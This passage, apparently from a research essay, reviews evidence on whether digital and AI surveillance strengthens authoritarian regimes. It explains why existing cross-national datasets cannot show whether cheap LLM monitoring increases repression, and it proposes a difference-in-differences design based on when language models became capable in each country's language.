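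The studies of China described earlier, in which facial recognition limited surges of unrest and new surveillance systems led to more political arrests, support both of Frantz and colleagues' main findings. Evidence from elsewhere is scarcer. The political scientist Sheena Greitens, quoted in Feldstein's 2022 essay, called rigorous evidence on the effects of Chinese surveillance technology outside China "thin to nonexistent". In Lahore, Pakistan, the government installed 8,000 cameras in 2016, but crime in the surrounding province of Punjab rose or stayed flat over the next several years. These crime figures do not show whether the cameras helped the police deal with protesters.

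Much of the later research examines when governments use digital tools rather than what the tools achieve. Daminov (2024), in *When Do Authoritarian Regimes Use Digital Technologies for Covert Repression?*, found that some technologically advanced autocracies rarely use them for covert repression, while some much less developed ones often do. Frantz and colleagues had similarly found that Eritrea and Tajikistan repressed more online than one would expect from their technical capacity; shutting off a network takes little skill. Feldstein (2021), in *The Rise of Digital Repression*, argues from fieldwork in Thailand, the Philippines and Ethiopia that a government's digital strategy depends not only on technology but also on its leaders, its existing level of repression and the capacity of the state.

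These findings make it less likely that a fall in price alone would push many rulers toward full control. They are weaker evidence about LLMs, because the crude methods poor governments use now don't let them learn what millions of people are saying. Rulers who could never afford that knowledge may behave differently once it is cheap.

*From Democracies to Autocracies* (Sania, Ziosi and Barez, 2026) compares six AI systems, including Xinjiang's policing platform and automatic number-plate readers in the United States. In both democracies and autocracies, it finds weak human oversight and government records that the police could reuse for other purposes. The comparison helps explain how such systems enable abuse, but six cases cannot show how often governments that acquire them become more repressive.

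### Why the data cannot settle the question

The simplest problem with the cross-national data is that most of it predates widely available LLMs. Guriev and Treisman's data end in 2015, and Frantz and colleagues' sample ends in 2017. Feldstein last updated the AI surveillance index in March 2022, eight months before the release of ChatGPT. The Digital Repression Index now runs to 2024, but that adds only two full years in which governments could have used widely available LLMs, and many would have spent those years testing and buying them.

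Even up-to-date ratings could miss a change in strategy. China's filtering score is already so close to the bottom of the scale that better software could barely lower it. Secrecy is a bigger problem, because a government's scores may not change if it quietly reads private messages to learn what people think and arrests nobody. Scores may also get worse when a government boasts about surveillance it cannot carry out.

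Like Chinese cities, national governments tend to adopt these tools when they expect trouble, which can make the tools look less effective than they are. If a government adopts them when protest is already at its peak, the tools may instead seem to cause a decline that would have happened anyway. Frantz and colleagues report, for example, that Cambodia had 36 anti-government protests in 2014 and only one in 2017, after the government had temporarily blocked Facebook and set up a team to monitor the internet. But the government had also used brute force against the protesters. The study looked at the previous year's repression, which reduces this timing problem but doesn't remove it.

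Most importantly, none of these datasets records what monitoring costs. The capacity ratings that Frantz and colleagues used cover cybersecurity, internet shutdowns, filtering and the regulation of online content, but not how many messages a government can read or how many staff it needs to read them. Freedom House asks whether the authorities can regularly intercept private messages, but this is only one of nine considerations combined into a single score out of 6. Without a measure of cost, researchers cannot check whether repression rose after monitoring became cheaper.

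### A more informative comparison

Comparing similar regimes that gained cheap classification at different times would be more informative. Differences in language offer one way to find such regimes. LLMs learned to handle widely written languages well before those with little online text, for reasons unrelated to how much unrest a government expected. Two rulers who relied on persuasion to a similar degree might therefore have been able to start classifying their citizens' posts cheaply several years apart.

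Suppose two countries each had 4 political arrests per million people a year. After LLMs become good at the first country's language, arrests there rise to 9 per million. In the second country, whose language the models still handle poorly, they rise to 6. Using difference-in-differences, as Xu did for Chinese counties, researchers would estimate the effect of cheap AI content analysis at 3 arrests per million, the difference between the two increases. When the models improve in the second country's language, arrests there should rise too. If they do not, something else probably explains the first country's extra arrests.

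Researchers would also have to measure persuasion. If arrests rose while the government produced less propaganda, that would suggest a move from influence operations toward full control. If arrests and propaganda both rose, the government would be using AI to do more of each, as the Chinese police teams that OpenAI described were doing. As a further check, researchers could include countries such as Nigeria, where most people use encrypted foreign apps and better language models should have less effect.

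Regimes collapse too rarely for survival to be a good outcome to study. If cheap monitoring cut the yearly chance of collapse from 3.7 to 2.4 percent, a drop as large as the difference Frantz and colleagues found between regimes, about five of 40 regimes would fall over five years instead of seven. Chance could easily produce that gap. Researchers could get an answer much sooner by studying arrests, which are more frequent, particularly if court records show whether a case began with a private message.

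This design has its own problems. Countries with widely written languages tend to be larger, and a government can use machine translation to compensate for a model that is weak in its language, which would shrink the difference between the two groups. Researchers would also need to know when each government began using the software. They could learn this from procurement notices for facial recognition in China, but few other autocracies publish as many, and a security service that uses an open-weight model may leave no purchase record.
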